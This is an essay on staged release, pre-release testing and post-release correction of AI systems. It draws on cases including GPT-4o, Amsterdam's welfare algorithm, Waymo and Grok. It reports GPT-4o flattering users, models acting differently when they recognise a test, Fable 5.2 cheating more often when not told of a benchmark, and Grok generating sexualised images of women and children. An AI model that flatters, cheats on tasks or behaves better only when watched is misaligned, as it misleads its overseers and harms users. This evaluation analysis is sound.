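In April 2026, Anthropic used staged release to reduce the damage from misuse it expected, whereas OpenAI had used it with GPT-2 mainly to find out whether people would misuse the model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to hack software, and gave it to selected organisations instead of the public. In a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes this as differential access, which gives defenders a tool before attackers can get it.

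Whether the restriction was justified depends partly on how good the model was at hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

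In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. The review distinguished two skills, one of which is exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Several of the early comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an older version of Mythos Preview or tests that both models had nearly mastered, which weakens some sceptics' view that Mythos Preview was no better.

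The gain was less clear for the other skill, finding new weaknesses. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people may have found more because they searched more. Earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses mattered.

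The owners of the repaired software benefit whether the discoveries came from the model's ability or the money spent on the search. The source matters more for judging the restriction, because attackers might have found many of the same weaknesses with models that were already public. The jump in the model's ability to exploit weaknesses is the better reason for the delay, since it shortens the time defenders have to repair a weakness after somebody finds it. The evidence doesn't show how many attacks the delay prevented, if any. Anthropic widened access in June when, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

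### Who should decide after a limited test

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to widen access. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) ask whether a regulator could improve on such decisions. In their model, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but the harm it might do to other people is more uncertain. The developer can release the system to everyone immediately or test it on a small group, and can withdraw it later.

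Approval alone isn't enough because it gives the developer no reason to reduce harm further once a system qualifies. Suppose a regulator approves any system whose benefits exceed its harm, and the developer can collect the whole benefit from its customers. One design is worth $100 million and does no harm. A more ambitious design is worth $110 million but does $60 million of harm to other people. The regulator would approve either, so the developer builds the second, although society gains only $50 million from it. Compulsory testing alone isn't enough either. The developer learns about the harm but may release the system anyway, because other people bear nearly all of the harm.

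Liability solves both problems if the developer can pay for all the harm it causes. It would earn only $50 million from the ambitious design after paying for the harm, so it would build the harmless one. Some evidence suggests that liability can replace review for certain medical devices. But a developer may be unable to pay for a very large harm, as Shavell argued. Suppose a system is worth $100 million and has a 20% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so society should not want it released. But if the developer can lose no more than its revenue, it still expects to make $80 million by releasing the system immediately.

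A compulsory test largely fixes this. If the test shows that the system would do $1 billion of damage, the developer has no reason to release it, because liability would take all of its revenue. If the test shows a harm smaller than the revenue, the developer would have to pay for it in full, so it releases the system only if that is still worthwhile. Testing and liability together come close to the best outcome in the model, without a regulator having to approve the release. The main drawback is that developers also have to test systems that were safe to release immediately.

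In the 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded instead that the regulator should limit the number of people in the test, then use the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In this version, the developer no longer chooses how novel the system is, but it is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm. This makes liability less effective even if the developer can pay. In the last example, a developer that thinks the chance of damage is 1%, not 20%, expects to pay only $10 million and releases the system. A regulator could charge optimistic developers more in advance, but it can't see what they believe, and they would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

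The two versions reach different conclusions because one is about overly ambitious developers and the other is about developers who sincerely underestimate the danger. Both problems seem likely in AI, so there is a reasonable case for using testing, approval and liability together, though neither version examines the two problems at once. In both versions, a limited test is the better choice only when uncertainty is high and people can reverse the first release. If they can't, the regulator in the 2026 version should allow or forbid the system at the start. Gans's model gives more support to staged release in that case, because stopping the expansion still limits the damage.

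A limited test also has to be large enough to reveal the harm. In the 2026 version, a larger test is more likely to produce useful information, and in the extreme case only release to everyone is certain to do so. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If a system seriously harms one user in 100,000, a test with 10,000 people has only about a 10% chance of revealing a case. Releasing the system to 100 million people would seriously harm about 1,000 of them.

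## Whether failures can be found before release

The two sides probably differ most over q, the term in the decision rule for the chance that review catches a serious flaw. That chance depends a lot on the kind of failure. Reviewers can foresee some failures because similar systems have already failed in the same way, as other chatbots had before Tay. Other failures come from a mismatch between a system and the people or records it deals with, and usually only a trial under real conditions reveals them. Still other failures are so rare, or depend so much on what users later do, that no test of a practical size is likely to reveal them before release.

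### A flaw that testers noticed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the flaw wasn't caught before release.

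OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, along with safety tests that mostly checked whether the model would help with malicious requests. Its own experts spent time talking to the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly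 off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage flattery, but its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague objection from experienced people. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

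OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measurement or a tester's judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned an extra trial phase for some releases, in which volunteer users would give feedback. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

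This failure was foreseeable, so it supports the view that better review would have helped. It also shows that limited releases can mislead, because the A/B test was a trial with real users and wrongly favored the update. People may enjoy flattery at first and suffer from it later, and a thumbs-up doesn't measure that harm. Full release exposed the problem within about two days, perhaps because many more people were using the model and could describe what bothered them. However, testers may well have had vague doubts about other updates that turned out to be fine. If OpenAI stops a launch every time somebody thinks a model feels slightly off, it will catch more flaws but also delay more good updates. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of such false alarms, so it is hard to tell how often the new policy will delay a good update.

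### What a live trial showed in Amsterdam

Amsterdam reviewed its Smart Check algorithm much more thoroughly. The city started designing it in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers were doing at the time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators could demand bank records or visit a home unannounced, and that more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

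Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to understand. It consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved.

Comments from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead.

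The city then tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that this first version was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training examples until most of this bias disappeared. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did.

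Neither claim held up in the live pilot in 2023, when the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying the applications that should be flagged. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project.

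A careful reviewer could have predicted part of this without a pilot. More than half of the training examples were cases that deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model was likely to flag too many. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by requiring a higher risk score. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% gap would then mean 120 men and about 146 women were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve.

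It was also unclear what would count as a failure. The first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks unfair to the Dutch. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. If the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, making a model fairer by one measure tends to make it less fair by the other. Testers can't settle which measure is right, so someone has to choose one before the test.

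As supporters of limited trials would hope, the pilot revealed problems that earlier tests had missed, while exposing relatively few people to them. It worked because the city had decided in advance to measure bias and accuracy, and was willing to stop. Still, some applicants faced real investigations because of a faulty model. If the city had listened to the Participation Council, it would have spared them and saved much of the roughly €535,000 it estimates it spent. The council also objected to profiling welfare applicants at all, and even a perfect pilot would not have answered that objection. But dropping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that he found this part of the decision difficult.

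### Failures too rare for a test to show

Smart Check's problems were common enough to show up in 1,600 applications. When a system has many millions of users, much rarer failures matter too, and simple statistics show how many of them a clean test could miss. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

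(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to think that a complication they have never seen can't happen. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 3%. The same calculation for an AI model that has 100 million conversations a day gives these figures:

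| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Testers can lower the limits a lot if they know where to look. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only in conversations about poisons, which make up one in 10,000. If all 10,000 clean tests are about poisons, the limit falls from 30,000 failures a day to three. The limit stays high for failures that nobody has thought of, because testers can't target them.

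*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied similar statistics to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Any death would lengthen the test, and even good cars will probably kill someone eventually. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a developer would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% difference, it would need 215 billion miles.

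More common failures are much easier to study. By the same method, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. But a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over that distance, too few for much of a comparison.

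By March 2026, after years of operation in several cities, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. Quartz (2026) reported that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. The total was still short of 275 million miles, though the fleet has probably passed that since, and the cars drove only on city roads that Waymo had already mapped. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain when driverless cars went on sale, even with simulations and other tests. They recommended pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

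### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers of language models have an advantage over carmakers because they can ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how close it comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such measurements to predict failures that had not appeared in their tests (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. But a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the next attempt, so Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that each query would produce a harmful answer. They called this the query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these get higher as the number of queries grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective one. Jones and colleagues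 found that the increase is fairly regular. It roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where

- Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches,
- c and k are constants, which they estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

In this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log Q(n) by the same proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. In base 10, −log Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again, to about 2.7, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460. Another reduction by a third gives the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about one in 60. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful answers, but the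 trend shows that they are likely once the model is in wide use.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on four models. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Within that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%, but this is enough to distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one. Forecasts that are too low are the most dangerous because they falsely reassure developers. The method's forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

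Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for key words. They then correctly predicted, 75% of the time, whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

A model can be likely to give someone dangerous instructions even if any single query is very unlikely to get them. For example, if people send 100,000 queries and each has a one-in-50,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

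This work weakens the claim that rare failures can only show up after release, but it has limits. The deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were at most a thousand times bigger than their tests, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. They assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, although attackers change their approach when it fails. A developer also has to decide which behaviour to look for, so the method could have helped OpenAI with GPT-4o only if OpenAI had thought to measure flattery. Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method after release, to warn developers that a model is getting close to a failure.

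### Tests that differ from real use

All of these statistics depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that the two differ and that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

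Part of the gap comes from the format of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it work through a task in several steps. Scaffolding that kept a question's content intact usually made little difference, but some kinds that broke up the question's structure made models less safe, by amounts that varied widely among the six models studied. Developers can fix much of this problem before release by testing a model in the forms customers will use. This is harder when customers build their own scaffolding, because the developer may not know what they will build.

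Some models can also now recognise a test and behave differently because of it, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), AAP's press release about the international report. A clean result from such a model is less reassuring, however many tests the developer runs, because the model might act differently when it does not detect a test.

The newest evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model and its test results. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, Anthropic reports on automated tests of the model's behaviour in which it also examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the test transcripts, there were signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a forum post, *Anthropic should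 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits Anthropic for measuring this but objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because readers need that estimate to know how far to trust the other results.

One small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. The same sentence lowered the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's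 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint about what the testers wanted. If the result holds more widely, tests that a model recognises could make it look several times more honest than it is. But the version without the hint still caught the model cheating in a third of attempts, so tests can reveal a lot if they don't announce themselves. They can also lower a developer's confidence. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

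Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer takes past conversations, removes identifying details, lets the new model write the next reply and checks the results. Reviewers then don't have to imagine every possible failure, and the model probably has fewer clues that it is in a test. The method is hardest to use when a model can operate other software, because the developer may have to recreate files and websites as they were during the original conversation. Old conversations also can't show what people will try once a model can do something new. The method requires conversations from an earlier release, so this kind of review relies partly on what people learned from the previous model's use. Outside reviewers seldom have such records, and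 the paper calls for better public collections of conversations so they can make their own comparisons.

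## Whether failures can be corrected after release

Fast correction is the main reason for accepting an early release. The decision rule includes it as r, the share of the harm that correction would avoid. For r to be high, someone has to notice the failure and report it, somebody with the power to act has to believe the report, and the developer has to change the system. The people already harmed also need compensation, which doesn't stop the failure but may be the only remedy left to them. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, the developer would fix 41% of failures, and victims would get both a fix and compensation in 33% of cases.

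People notice sudden, visible harm most easily. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produce a single event to report. Outsiders also need access to look for problems. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, complains that X (formerly Twitter) blocked the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's research into such images.

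Reporting is harder for people who don't know that an AI system was involved, or who can't easily speak for themselves. None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Each reached the databases through someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a person bringing a lawsuit.

A company may honestly doubt a report of a failure, since users also complain about systems that work as intended, but doubting it also saves money. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to extract the responses to AI failures from news articles on 9,705 database entries. They found some response in 71% of the articles, and only about 1% of the responses were denials, refusals or deliberate delays. But they used only one article per entry, usually the first, and counted promises as responses whether or not anyone kept them, so their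 figures don't measure how often the fixes worked.

Compensation works best when the loss is small and clear. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger who relied on a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. A family would find it much harder to prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide over thousands of messages, and money would be a poor remedy even if they succeeded.

### How often monitoring leaves a trace

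In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined whether the duties meant to catch failures were visible when AI systems failed. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed those involving malicious misuse, misinformation, scams or copyright disputes, which left 480.

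Software then searched the reports and the database's fields for evidence of nine duties. Two came from the EU's AI Act, five from a voluntary framework by the U.S. standards agency NIST, and two from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For each duty that applied, the software rated the incident as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, or recorded that there wasn't enough evidence. For example, it counted words such as "recall" and "shutdown" as evidence that somebody had withdrawn the system.

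| Duty | What the reports showed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reporting serious incidents (AI Act) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents where the duty applied |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Some evidence in 9.4% |
| Withdrawing a faulty system (NIST) | Some evidence in 57.5% |
| Data protection duties overall (GDPR) | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

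Internal monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 failures. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456. The software rated 87.5% of the internally detected failures as at least partially compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. For the NIST framework, the figures were 95.8% and 58.1%. Forty-seven failures (9.8% of the total) were non-compliant under at least two of the three sets of rules.

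The gap between 87.5% and 5.3% is much less meaningful than it looks because the rating for monitoring depended partly on how a failure came to light. A failure detected internally was therefore likely to pass almost by definition. Mumtaz and her co-authors also didn't check the automated ratings against experts' judgements. They report that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but this duty isn't among the nine in their coding table, so it is unclear how they measured it. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, and the NIST framework is voluntary, so "non-compliant" often can't mean that anyone broke a rule.

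The figure of 24 out of 480 has a different problem. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, failures that companies find and fix quietly seldom reach a public database. If companies caught 900 of every 1,000 failures themselves, and three of these became public along with 50 of the 100 they missed, internal monitoring would account for only about 6% of public failures despite catching 90% of all failures. The study therefore shows that outsiders noticed nearly all the failures that became public, but it can't show that monitoring usually fails. The 57.5% figure suggests that companies often withdraw faulty systems, although Mumtaz and colleagues say companies typically did so after harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

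### The images made with Grok

Correction can go badly even when everyone can see the failure, as it did with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI also owns X, where Grok has an account. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

Requests surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

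The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated about three million sexualised images over eleven days, based on a random sample of 20,000 images. Its count included men, children and anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the center scaled up to an estimated total of 23,000. Sampling error alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate shows how many of the adults had consented, though many plainly had not.

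X had plenty of warning that Grok was generating sexualized images of women and children. By January 3, a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). On January 5, AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images. The British regulator Ofcom contacted X the same day and set a deadline of January 9, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). On January 6, X's head of product announced record engagement on the network without mentioning the images.

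X made its first change on January 8, when it limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but at the average rate for the period, Grok would have posted about a million more sexualised images of women between January 3 and January 8. On January 14, X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and announced blocks in places where such images are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

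The correction was also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still fulfilled requests for leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still on X on January 15. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, but gave no date for the tests.

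Some governments, including Malaysia's, quickly banned Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that new safety measures led some of them to lift their bans. Formal investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom opened one on January 12 and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October 14, when it narrowed the case to illegal content, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission had not reached a decision in its own investigation by early December.

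Fines would not compensate the people in the pictures, who have to go to court themselves. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

A competent review would very likely have caught this problem, since tools for undressing people in photographs already existed. EU law required X to assess such risks, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The case supports review before release, but not a review whose scope the company can choose. It is weaker evidence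 against fast correction in general, because X could probably have limited the feature days earlier if it had wanted to.

### Hosted models and open weights

Grok's account ran on a hosted model, meaning one that stays on its owner's computers. The owner can change such a model for everybody within hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and can also see how people use it and cut off someone who misuses it. But these measures don't remove what the model has already produced, and people can keep copies of an image long after X deletes the post.

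Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. If they find a flaw, they can replace the file with a corrected one, but copies already downloaded still work. Nobody has a full list of the people who have those copies, and the developer can't see what those people do with the model.

How much this matters depends on whether the people running the model want the flaw fixed. If 10,000 organisations have downloaded a model that sometimes gives the wrong dose for a medicine, most will gladly install a correction, so r may be fairly high, though lower than for a hosted model. But if the flaw is that the model will edit photographs to make people appear naked, and 50 of the 10,000 run websites that sell this service, a correction that reaches only the other 9,950 prevents almost none of the harm. People can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a corrected copy.

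Open weights have an advantage when the owner is slow or unwilling to fix a flaw. Outside researchers can study the flaw directly, and anyone who runs a copy can fix it without waiting for permission. With Grok, everyone depended on a single company's decision. But this advantage is small for deliberate misuse, which open weights make very hard to stop.

Governments can still act against the services that people build. On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers now need adequate safeguards, such as tools to detect abuse, before they can put a system on the market. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available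 in the EU a day after the ban. One day is too short to judge a ban, but it shows that making a service illegal doesn't by itself take it offline.

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so even someone who favours early release has a good reason to want a more careful review before that step. The developer can host the model first, correct the problems that show up in real use, and publish the weights later.

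### What incident databases can show

If correction generally works, AI systems should do less harm per use over time. Incident databases can't easily show whether this is happening. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a separate monitor that collects news reports automatically. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, that monitor counted 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The difference comes largely from how the two collect and count reports.

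Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

The number of reports alone doesn't show whether harm per use rose or fell. If the share of harm reported stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, a 55% rise in reports would mean that harm per use rose by 55% if use was unchanged, but fell by 22% if use doubled.

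The share of failures that gets reported also changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI produces more reports, but individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Reports can also arrive months late, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes, so the latest figures are unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the U.S. securities regulator, except Alphabet. This may have as much to do with OpenAI's fame and number of users as with its safety.

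Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

So total harm rose while each conversation became safer. The AI Incident Database had only two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and some of them were about safety tests or general warnings. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every company's chatbot. After allowing for this sort of uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% chance that use had grown without a rise in harm per use, and a 10% chance that harm per use had risen. The remaining results were too close to classify.

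These figures are some of the better evidence that failures can be corrected after release. The estimated share of good responses from ChatGPT's default model rose from about 40% to 80% in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced a new model, and to 92% after an update in October. But the share had been around 40% for the previous nineteen months, and millions of people had these conversations before it improved.

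### What aviation and car recalls add

People who favour early release can reply that these problems come from weak institutions, which governments could strengthen. Aviation is their best example. Airlines must report accidents, and investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer recover the flight recorders and publish the cause. A regulator can then order a fix for every aircraft of the same type. Similarly, an American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator and the owners, and repair the cars for free.

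Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic monitoring of incidents with making aviation, nuclear power and medicine safer. This is a good reason to think that people can learn from failure, but it doesn't show that review before release is unnecessary. Regulators also have to approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, so some of aviation's safety record is due to approval.

AI meets some of the conditions that make this kind of learning possible:

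| Condition | Aircraft and cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires reports of serious failures | Yes | In a few places, for some systems |
| Investigators can trace the cause | Usually, from recorders and damaged parts | Sometimes, if the developer shares its records |
| Other companies learn what happened | Often, from public reports | Only if someone chooses to publish |
| The fix reaches every copy | Mostly, though some owners ignore recalls | Yes for hosted models, no for copied weights |
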